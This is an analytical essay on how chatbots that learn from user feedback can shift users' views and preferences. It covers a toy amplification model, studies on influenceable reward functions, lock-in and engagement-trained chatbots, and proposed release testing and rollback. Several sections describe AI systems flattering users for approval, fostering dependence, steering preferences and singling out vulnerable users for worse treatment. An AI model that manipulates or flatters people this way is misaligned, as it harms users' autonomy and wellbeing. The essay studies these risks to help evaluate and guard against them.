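Let $v_t$ be the strength of a user's view after $t$ rounds of conversation, with 0 as neutral. The system answers more strongly than the user by a fraction $a$, and the user then moves a fraction $k$ of the way towards the answer:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+k\,\big[(1+a)\,v_t-v_t\big]=(1+ka)\,v_t$$

Suppose the system answers 10% more strongly than the user feels and the user moves a fifth of the way toward the answer, so $a=0.1$ and $k=0.2$. If she starts out annoyed with her sister at a strength of 10, the answer has a strength of 11 and she moves to 10.2. The next answer is 11.22 and she moves to about 10.4. Her view grows by 2% a round, which is too little to alarm anybody at any single step, but it doubles in about 35 rounds, since $1.02^{35}\approx 2$.

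The doubling depends on the system updating to her latest view each time. If it learned her view once and then stopped, its answer would stay at 11 and she would never move past it. After ten rounds she would be at about 10.9. The gap between the system's answer and her view would have shrunk from 1 to 0.1, and the company might take this as proof that the system had learned her view correctly from the start.

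The model also assumes that nothing else in her life affects her view. Suppose that in each round her friends, or her sister, pull her a fraction $b$ of the way back to where she started. If $b$ is larger than $ka$, her view settles at

$$v^{*}=\frac{b}{b-ka}\,v_0$$

With a pull of 5% her view levels off at 16.7, and with 10% it levels off at 12.5. With a pull of 2% or less, it grows without limit. Other things could also stop the growth. People may trust a source less as it becomes more extreme, and a system that answered 10% more mildly than the user would halve her view in about 34 rounds. All these numbers are invented, and $k=0.2$ is probably high for a view that someone has held for years.

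The result is different if the system learns from everyone together. Suppose two users have views of 10 and −10, and a shared system answers 10% more strongly than their average. The average is 0, so both users move a fifth of the way towards 0 each round, and their disagreement halves in about three rounds. People who are equally easy to influence can therefore become more extreme or more alike, depending on whose views the system learns from.

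### Which version of the person should count

Engineers could try to prevent all this by giving the system a better goal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what that goal could be. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single reward function. They let the function depend on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. The total to maximise over $H$ steps is then

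$$U=R_{\theta}(x_0)+R_{\theta}(x_1)+\dots+R_{\theta}(x_{H-1})$$

Here $x_t$ consists of the situation at step $t$, the system's action and the situation that results. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which $\theta$ to use, such as the person's state at each moment ($\theta_t$), at the start ($\theta_0$) or at the end ($\theta_H$).

Suppose that each week a fitness app can either push Leo to exercise or leave him alone. Leo hates exercise and rates a week of pushing at −10, but after one such week he enjoys exercise and rates pushing at +10. If the app then leaves him alone for a week, he goes back to hating exercise. He rates being left alone at 0 whether or not he enjoys exercise. The table shows what the app would do over three weeks under each of the eight goals that Carroll and colleagues compare.

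| Whose judgement counts | What the app does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leo at each moment | Pushes (−10 + 10 + 10 = 10) | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Leo at the end, looking back | Pushes (30) | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Leo at the start | Leaves him alone (pushing scores −30) | Holds him to what he wanted when the system first learned from him |
| Leo as he would have become without the app | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on that |
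| Leo at each moment, if the app doesn't change him | Leaves him alone | May rule out nearly everything |
| Leo this week, with no thought for later | Leaves him alone | Overlooks harm that comes later |
| One version of Leo that the designers pick | Depends on their choice | The designers have to decide who Leo should be |
| Every possible Leo, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the app | Leaves him alone | One objection can block everything |

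Most readers would probably like the app to push, at least gently. But suppose a "push" means persuading Leo to spend the evening chatting with the app instead of seeing his friends. He dislikes this at first and later prefers it. All the numbers in the example and the answers in the table stay the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With a different story, the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. A goal based only on these numbers therefore can't permit the first change and forbid the second.

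A system that sticks to what a person wanted at the start may still change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that followed his original wishes would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. Retraining the system regularly may not help either, because someone it has already changed may ask to stay that way.

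Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. Pushing Leo benefits the app only from the third week, so an app that planned two weeks ahead would gain nothing by changing him. But a system with a short horizon also misses delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the site less tomorrow, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

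Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary chatbot training most resembles the second row of the table, because people judge a reply after it has already affected them. Their examples are tiny, and each shows only that a goal can fail, not how often it would. The examples also assume that the system knows exactly what every version of the person wants and how one version turns into another. Real systems know much less, but the goals fail even with this knowledge, so the difficulty isn't just a shortage of data. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

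### Changes measured in people

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

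Fifty new people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, they gave their own answer in each trial before seeing the network's. These initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials, so people had absorbed the network's bias instead of just deferring to its answers.

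When the researchers put people in the network's place, the bias didn't grow. It mattered both what the answers were and where people thought they came from:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 54.6% |

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. With accurate labels that leaned 3 percentage points towards "more sad", a network leaned by the same 3 points. With random labels that had the same slight lean, it answered "more sad" every time, since that was the only pattern to learn. Systems that learn from users may exaggerate biases in the same way, because users' ratings and complaints are also noisy.

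But Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once. They didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so they didn't test whether the bias would have kept growing. Judging faces for half a second is also very different from deciding what to value. And an algorithm's influence can be good for people. In another task, about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate.

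More recent evidence concerns what people want, rather than what they perceive. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had initially wanted a human.

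Shi and colleagues followed this with a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people chatted with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. People could choose an AI, a human or both for personal matters. The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The shift occurred only when conversations turned personal. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we don't know how much the answers would have changed in a month without it. If using ChatGPT did cause the shift, a company would see more people bringing their troubles to the chatbot and could easily mistake this for demand that was already there.

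Other shifts fade quickly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The others read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. In a values survey immediately afterwards, those who had chatted put 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight on personal interests relative to social ones. The shift was small to moderate and much the same for all three chatbots. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

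A system that infers people's values from conversations measures those values at the wrong time, while the conversation is still influencing them. But measuring them later may not always be enough. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot that deliberately argued for a moral judgement changed people's judgements for two weeks.

### The lock-in hypothesis

None of these experiments followed the loop for many rounds, so the long-run claims depend on mathematics and simulation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that people and AI systems that keep learning from each other will come to share false beliefs that evidence can hardly change.

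In their mathematical model, a group of $N-1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which has learned from everyone. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its opinion already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on. If $\lambda_1$ is how far the AI trusts each person and $\lambda_2$ how far each person trusts the AI, the group is certain to miss the truth when

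$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for the group to go wrong. This depends on the AI becoming more confident with every person it hears from. If the AI instead treats the whole crowd as no better informed than one typical member, then $\lambda_1=1/(N-1)$, and the group goes wrong only if $\lambda_2$ is above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than their own evidence. The proof also concerns quantities that have a true value, so it doesn't carry over directly to human values, where there may be no measurement to correct people.

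Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The authority's opinions came from the group. The group ended up near one extreme on each of the four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young.

There is good reason to discount this, because simulated people who change their minds too readily could converge when real people wouldn't. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments and update their opinions, and then had six language models imitate each person. The simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real ones, though by less each time, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing.

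Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, measuring how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages were. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, as one would expect if new versions had learned users' ideas and were repeating them. But other differences between versions, or a change in who was using the site, could also explain these downturns. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six of their measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage, which seems fair.

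People might also drift apart instead of together. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) started from an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, and Democrats Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback, based on opinion surveys, from audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. After training, the models in each pair gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. Some of this was probably random variation between training runs, but the average difference went in the expected political direction every time.

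In a smaller test, run only once, Törnberg and colleagues replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population, and disagreement between the models fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. Pooling feedback therefore looks like a good way to stop models from drifting apart, though in the small model above it also makes people more alike. The models in this study did change, but the feedback was synthetic, and the full cycle of choosing, training and choosing again took place only in a simulation.

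### Training chatbots to keep people talking

Some companies have trained directly on whether users stay. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked at Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained a reward model on records of what users did after each reply. The chatbot then wrote several replies, usually four, and sent the one the reward model scored highest. In a 30-day A/B test, the researchers compared chatbots using three versions of the reward model with a chatbot that had none.

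| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. In the table, the version with the longest conversations kept the fewest extra users, which suggests that longer conversations and return visits have somewhat different causes.

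Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations and returning users as signs that people enjoyed the app, and many surely did. But they didn't measure whether people were better off, or whether what they wanted had changed after a month. A user counts as retained whether she returns because the chatbot is good company or because she has stopped calling her friends. The 28-day trial with ChatGPT makes the second possibility more plausible, but it didn't involve training for engagement, so it is still an inference that such training makes people want more of the chatbot.

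### What recommender systems suggest

Websites that choose the next video or post have been learning from their users for much longer. Carroll and colleagues place them in the first row of the table because their reward is usually the user's clicks or viewing time at each moment, which reflect whatever state of mind the user is in by then.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work from 2009 to 2020 in which feedback made people's choices more alike and popular items more popular. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds a finding that this convergence brought no overall gain in satisfaction. It also cites a Facebook experiment in which changes to the feeds of 689,003 people altered the emotions they expressed in their own posts, though even a tiny effect is detectable in a sample that large. In a second experiment it cites, people who lost access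 to Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This is good evidence that using Facebook had changed them, but it can't separate the effect of the ranking system from that of their friends' posts.

Later evidence on whether recommendations trap people in echo chambers is more mixed. Qiu and colleagues list randomised trials that found such effects, studies that found the opposite, and reviews that reached no definite conclusion. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* notes that spirals of choice and influence don't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken them. Those experiences correspond to $b$ in the small model.

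Recommenders are also an imperfect comparison for chatbots, because a recommender fits its choices to each user, whereas companies mostly train a chatbot's weights on feedback pooled from all users. That makes convergence the more likely danger for chatbots, at least until memory and personas make them as personalized as a video feed.

### Teachers, friends and legitimate influence

People also change through their teachers and friends, and few would want to be protected from that. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues against freezing people's preferences because doing so could prevent the experiences through which values develop. Carroll and colleagues point out that a tutoring or therapy chatbot that never influenced anyone would be useless.

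It isn't clear that AIs are more influential than people. In the experiment with the faces, participants changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them and 11% when a person did. But when Naito and Shirado described everyday situations similar to the two boxes, a prediction by a human expert swayed people somewhat more than one by an AI.

AI systems differ from human teachers and friends in their incentives and the scale of their influence. A good teacher hopes her pupils will learn to manage without her, while a system rewarded when users return has an incentive to keep them dependent. A friend who exaggerates reaches a few people, who have other friends to contradict him, but a popular chatbot with the same habit could push millions of people in the same direction, including the friends who might have contradicted it.

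Researchers have proposed several ways to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. The last row of the table shows one, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. It forbids pushing Leo but would allow a milder plan, such as a weekly walk that he rates at 1 now and would rate at 5 once he enjoys exercise. The walk is allowed because he would gain by either rating.

*Constructive Alignment* instead proposes limiting how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from a baseline path. In the small model, a 20% limit on total change would stop the drift in the tenth round, while a limit of 3% a round would never stop it. These limits would also treat Leo's new love of exercise and his new dependence on the app alike if both developed at the same pace.

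*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes changes in a person's moral judgements by their cause. The system should give her later decisions more weight if her judgements have shifted because she has thought harder about them, but treat mere fluctuations as noise. This comes closer to what people usually mean by legitimate influence, but the company would have to know why she changed, and it can seldom learn that from chat logs.

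The company could also ask people which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting the reward function rate changes from one state of mind to another, as well as what happens within each. Leo might say in advance that he would like to become someone who enjoys running and would hate to become someone who prefers an app to his friends. His answer would let the company distinguish these two cases, which it couldn't do from the numbers in the table. Some people would rule out many changes. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. But people can't always foresee how they would feel about a life they haven't tried. The company would also have to ask early, because after a year the app might have shaped Leo's answer.

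## Testing a model that has learned from its users

Suppose a company has trained its chatbot on a month of users' reactions and must decide whether to release the new version. High ratings aren't enough to justify a release, as OpenAI's failed review in April 2025 showed. A more careful review could take five steps, ordered so that few people are at risk until the model has passed the early ones.

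| Step | Who is at risk | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with a written standard | Nobody | Broken rules that someone thought to test | Situations that no tester imagined |
| Test groups of users separately | Nobody, if testers use old or simulated conversations | Harm to a few people that an average hides | Groups that testers can't identify |
| Look at outcomes after some time | Volunteers | Advice that pleases at first and turns out badly | Harm slower than the trial |
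| Release to few users | A small random share | Faults that appear only with real requests and tools | Very rare harm, and harm that needs many users |
| Keep the means to roll back | Everyone | Nothing new, but it shortens the damage | Whatever users have already done |

### Comparing the model with a written standard

OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Alongside *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. A company could run such tests before and after training on feedback and compare the results for each statement. The comparison should show if the model has become more flattering, even when its overall score has risen.

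Testing a model on a few examples can reveal a common fault but will often miss an occasional one. If a model breaks a rule in 5% of the situations where it applies, a test of five scenarios will miss the fault 77% of the time, since $0.95^5\approx0.77$. OpenAI warns that some situations appear only at scale, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. An LLM judge that favours a polished style may also pass bad answers.

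The standard itself may be vague where it matters most. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the October 2026 version of the Spec with the previous one. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Tests built from such examples would be too easy. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world now publish model specs, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

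### How many conversations to read

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the new model harms them in 5% of their conversations and nobody else. If they chat as often as other people, harm occurs in $0.02\times0.05=0.001$, or 0.1%, of all conversations. The chance that a random sample of $n$ conversations contains at least one case is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of harmful conversations. To make that chance 95%, the company needs

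$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

With $p=0.001$ that comes to 2,995 conversations. If the company samples only from the vulnerable group, $p$ is 0.05 and 59 conversations are enough.

This assumes that whoever reads the conversations recognises every case. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained to spot exploitation were right only 79% of the time. A single case also doesn't show that the new model is worse, because the old one may have harmed people too. The company wants to know whether the rate has gone up. The last row of the table gives the sample needed from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that harm in the vulnerable group has doubled from 2.5% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level.

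| | Random conversations | Vulnerable group only |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance that the sample contains a case | 2,995 | 59 |
| 95% chance that a 79% accurate detector flags a real case | 3,791 | 75 |
| False alarms in that second sample | about 800 | about 15 |
| Noticing that harm has doubled, per version | about 47,000 | about 900 |

Real vulnerable groups may be smaller. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in one in 300 conversations. If a model did harm in 5% of those, the company would need about 18,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful case. If it sampled only from the vulnerable group, it would still need just 59.

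The conversations should also come from different people. The model might harm only the one user in 20 who is vulnerable, but do so every time they chat, and 59 conversations with the same six people would probably include no such user.

A sample with no harmful conversations doesn't rule out rare harm. If 2,995 random conversations contain no harm, the rate is probably below 0.1%. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustrative figure for a chatbot. At that volume, a rate below 0.1% could still mean up to 100,000 harmful conversations a day.

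### Finding the vulnerable users

The arithmetic is a strong reason to test the model separately on vulnerable users, but the company has to identify them first. Sharma and colleagues did this with a language model, which rated vulnerability as severe when a user seemed to be in an acute crisis or immediate danger.

Even a crude classifier of this kind can help. Suppose it finds 80% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Only about a quarter of the flagged users would be vulnerable, but 242 conversations from flagged users would be enough, compared with 2,995 random ones. But the classifier would miss the other 20% of vulnerable users. If the model has learned to recognise vulnerable people by a clue the classifier doesn't use, such as the favourite colour in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the users the model treats worst could be the ones missing from the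 sample.

The search intrudes on users' privacy even when it works. To find people in crisis, a company has to search everyone's conversations, including those of the 98% who aren't vulnerable, for signs of illness, grief or isolation. A list of the people it found would be useful to fraudsters and advertisers. The list could also end up in the model's own memory notes, where it would help the model choose whom to manipulate.

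Sharma and colleagues limited this risk by having software read the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones. But privacy restrictions also confined them to single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person who became more dependent over several weeks. A company that links a user's conversations can detect slower harm, but doing so creates a profile that would do damage if it leaked. It seems better to label conversations rather than people, and to delete the labels after the test. To study slow changes, the company can recruit volunteers who agree to be followed over time, though people in a crisis are unlikely to sign up.

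Old conversations can replace some of this searching. Anthropic had newer models continue difficult conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Among its 2025 models, Opus 4.5 continued them appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. The test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, which is useful because people may carry a conversation over from one version to the next. It doesn't measure how often the new model would start badly itself.

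### Asking people after they have seen the consequences

Delayed feedback is what a user gives once she knows how things turned out, like Marta's regret the next morning. When people rate advice on the spot, they are partly predicting how it will turn out, and the model can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that this gives the model an incentive to make people too optimistic, so they showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for ratings.

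Besides the shopping chatbot, the researchers tested the method on advice about restaurants and courses. In each case, the customer had three options and had to ask about their eight features. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared the chatbot's answers. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 more for validation. They trained smaller Llama models with and without the simulated outcomes.

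The researchers then tested two of the shopping models on 200 people, 100 per model. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

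| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Given how much the immediate ratings varied between people, an A/B test based on them would need about 6,200 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.05 between these models. A company that detected the gap would then pick the wrong model. With ratings given after the outcome, about 25 users in each group would be enough to find the right one.

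This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter more than the number of ratings, but the setting suited the method. The products were imaginary, the requirement wasn't the participant's own, and buyers could learn immediately whether the product met it. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a participant wrongly talked out of a suitable television had no reason to lower her rating of the chatbot. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

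Outside the laboratory, the consequences of an assistant's advice often come late and are hard to interpret. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives the example of job applications and business decisions, which depend on so many things that people may not be able to trace a failure to the assistant. A candle seller could also blame honest advice for poor sales caused by a wet summer. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model balances such effects on average, because a wet summer affects both groups.

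A bigger problem is that many people never report back. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% that they had adopted false beliefs. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may not return to say so. A company should therefore survey a random sample of users, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, and ask about facts as well as satisfaction. Asking Marta whether the reply was still on the review site would have got a more useful answer than asking her for another thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

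### Trials that follow people for longer

Later experiments followed people for days or weeks, but they measured the effects of using AI and didn't train a model on the results. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a persona based on a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

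Over the five days, people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed more because of repeated use than because of personalisation. Without the third version, the researchers could easily have mistaken the effect of time for an effect of personalisation. A company that follows its users after an update can make the same mistake unless some of them stay on the old model. It also has to count the people who drop out. The DeepMind trial excluded anyone who missed a session, which may have removed the people who liked the conversations least.

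*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 625 people either to give up AI assistants or to keep using them. The researchers balanced the two groups by how heavily people used AI and how old their accounts were. They measured loneliness, mood and wellbeing at the start and the end, and sent eleven daily surveys on topics such as how many people participants had interacted with. Two weeks after the final survey, they checked whether the changes had lasted.

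In the trial, people who gave up AI became less lonely and more sociable. The result concerns AI assistants in general, so it can't show that any particular update did harm. A company could still use the same measures to compare two versions of its model, and they would be much harder to improve by flattery than a rating of the chatbot. But each comparison takes weeks, so a company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor did, could not test every version this way. It could instead compare one version from each month with one from the month before.

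### Releasing to a few people and going back

Small trials are useful partly because people can still read the conversations. Before their main study, Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind ran a two-day pilot with 119 people. When they read the conversations, they noticed that the model was escalating the emotional content, and they changed its instructions in all three versions. People might well have rated those conversations highly, so ratings alone could have missed the problem.

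Releasing a new model to a small share of users can still harm many people. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and the new model does harm in 0.1% of its conversations, releasing it to 1% of users would cause about 1,000 harmful conversations daily. A first stage of 30,000 conversations would contain about 30 harmful ones, which should be enough to find the problem if staff check the vulnerable group separately. The company should also decide in advance which results will stop the release, because a team that has worked on a model for months will find reasons to discount bad results.

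A small release can't show harm that takes a year to develop. It also can't show what happens when a whole circle of friends gets the same advice, or when press coverage attracts hostile users, as it did with BlenderBot 3.

Once everyone has the model, the damage depends on how quickly the company can withdraw it. If a bad release caused 100,000 harmful conversations a day, and the company took three days to notice and one to reverse it, there would be 400,000 harmful conversations. To reverse a release quickly, the company has to keep the old weights and instructions in working order and give someone on duty the authority to restore them. Releasing changes separately also helps, because the company can then withdraw a bad one without losing the useful ones.

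After a company restores a model's old weights, the model may still read memory notes about users that the faulty version saved. The faulty version will also have collected feedback, including some thumbs-ups for the behaviour that caused the rollback. The company therefore has to record which version each note and rating came from, and keep those from the faulty version out of later conversations and training. A rollback also can't unsend messages or restore the candle seller's job.

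### Learning from users or following a document

A company could avoid many of these difficulties by training its model to follow a written document instead of learning from users' reactions. OpenAI argues that making the document public lets people tell faults from intended behaviour and gives them something specific to criticise. It adds that intelligence alone can't determine how to trade one value against another, so even a very capable model needs guidance from people. A document is also much harder to corrupt than a reward signal, because 50 hostile accounts can't change it through their feedback.

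A document, however, contains only what its authors thought of. They mostly work for the company, and may not know that a phrase they consider polite insults many Deaf people. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but can go wrong in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic therefore keeps a few fixed limits and otherwise tries to teach Claude judgement. Mowshowitz sees a real contrast with OpenAI's Spec, which he reads as rules of action. But neither kind of document can record what tone the regulars at Marta's café expect.

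Askell and colleagues also worry that training a model on a narrow behavior can change how it behaves more broadly. A model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. If they are right, feedback that rewards curt replies to bad reviews might also teach a model something about how to treat people in general. This is another reason to test every rule after an update, including those that seem unrelated to the feedback.

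The two approaches can work together if the document limits what feedback may change. In symbols, the company looks for the model $\theta$ that solves

$$\max_\theta A(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_j(\theta)\le v_j(\theta_{\text{old}})\ \text{ for every protected rule } j$$

Here $A$ is users' approval, preferably measured after some delay, and $v_j$ is how often the model breaks rule $j$ in tests. Suppose the old model has an approval of 0.70 and makes false claims about customers in 2% of its drafts. A version that writes shorter drafts gets 0.74 and makes false claims in 1.9%. A version that also blames the customer gets 0.79 and makes false claims in 4.5%. The company would release the version that only shortens the drafts.

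OpenAI lets its models adjust tone and style to hints from the user, but wants truthfulness and objectivity to change only on explicit instruction. The October version of its Model Spec keeps this distinction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that she wants one from what it thinks she would like to hear. These rules are about conversations. If they were applied to training, clicks could make a model briefer or warmer but not less honest.

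The limit is only as good as the tests behind it, which would have to detect problems like a failed booking. A limit can also preserve a mistake, so users need some way to challenge it. OpenAI says it revises the Spec partly in response to public feedback. This process is much slower than a reward signal, but people have to argue for a change, and everyone can see what changed.

### What the companies promise about wellbeing and engagement

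OpenAI has committed to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The October Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". One of its examples, much like Marta's case, concerns a user who might later regret an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. OpenAI wants to avoid paternalism as well as flattery. Marta's chatbot could therefore suggest waiting until morning, and write the curt reply if she still wanted it.

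Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing and to avoid flattery. Askell and colleagues also want it not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. They accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

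These are sensible aims, and they rule out training a chatbot simply to keep people talking. They put fewer limits on training it to win users' approval. A company could sincerely believe that thumbs-ups measure benefit and reward them, and it also decides for itself which time on its site is beneficial. Both companies state that their models don't yet fully behave as the documents describe. Outsiders would learn more from published results on delayed outcomes than from further promises.

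### Teaching one user's chatbot or everyone's

A company that accepts a lesson still has to decide how widely to apply it. In the earlier example, 1,000 people ask for a pasta recipe, 30 of them are vegan, and 20 of those ask for a change. Suppose a suitable recipe is worth 1 to a vegan, and an unwanted vegan recipe is worth -0.2 to anyone else. Giving everyone the vegan version has a total value of $30-970\times0.2=-164$. Saving the preference in the profiles of the 20 who asked produces a gain of 20 and harms nobody.

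The answer is different if those 20 people point out that a recipe boils kidney beans too briefly to make them safe. If the correction stays in their profiles, the other 980 people keep a recipe that could make them ill. Facts are worth spreading to everyone once someone has checked them, while tastes mostly belong in a profile. Many lessons fall between the two. If thousands of café owners have separately asked for shorter replies, the company could try shorter replies for café owners in general, after reviewing the change as it would any other update.

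Keeping a lesson in one user's profile stops a mistake from spreading to other users, but the mistake can still harm that user. In the DeepMind trial, people with personalised chatbots differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. According to Mowshowitz, the October Spec has several new pages meant to prevent mistakes like the cold apology to Marta's supplier. They tell the model to use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request.

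Profiles also make testing harder, because each one changes the model's behaviour slightly and no company can test a billion of them. A company can test a new model with a sample of profiles, including some that suggest loneliness or a weakness for praise.

Users usually can't tell where their feedback will go. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends telling them whether it will change future answers just for them or for everybody. Such a notice would probably change what people click, as the notice about training did in the ultimatum game.
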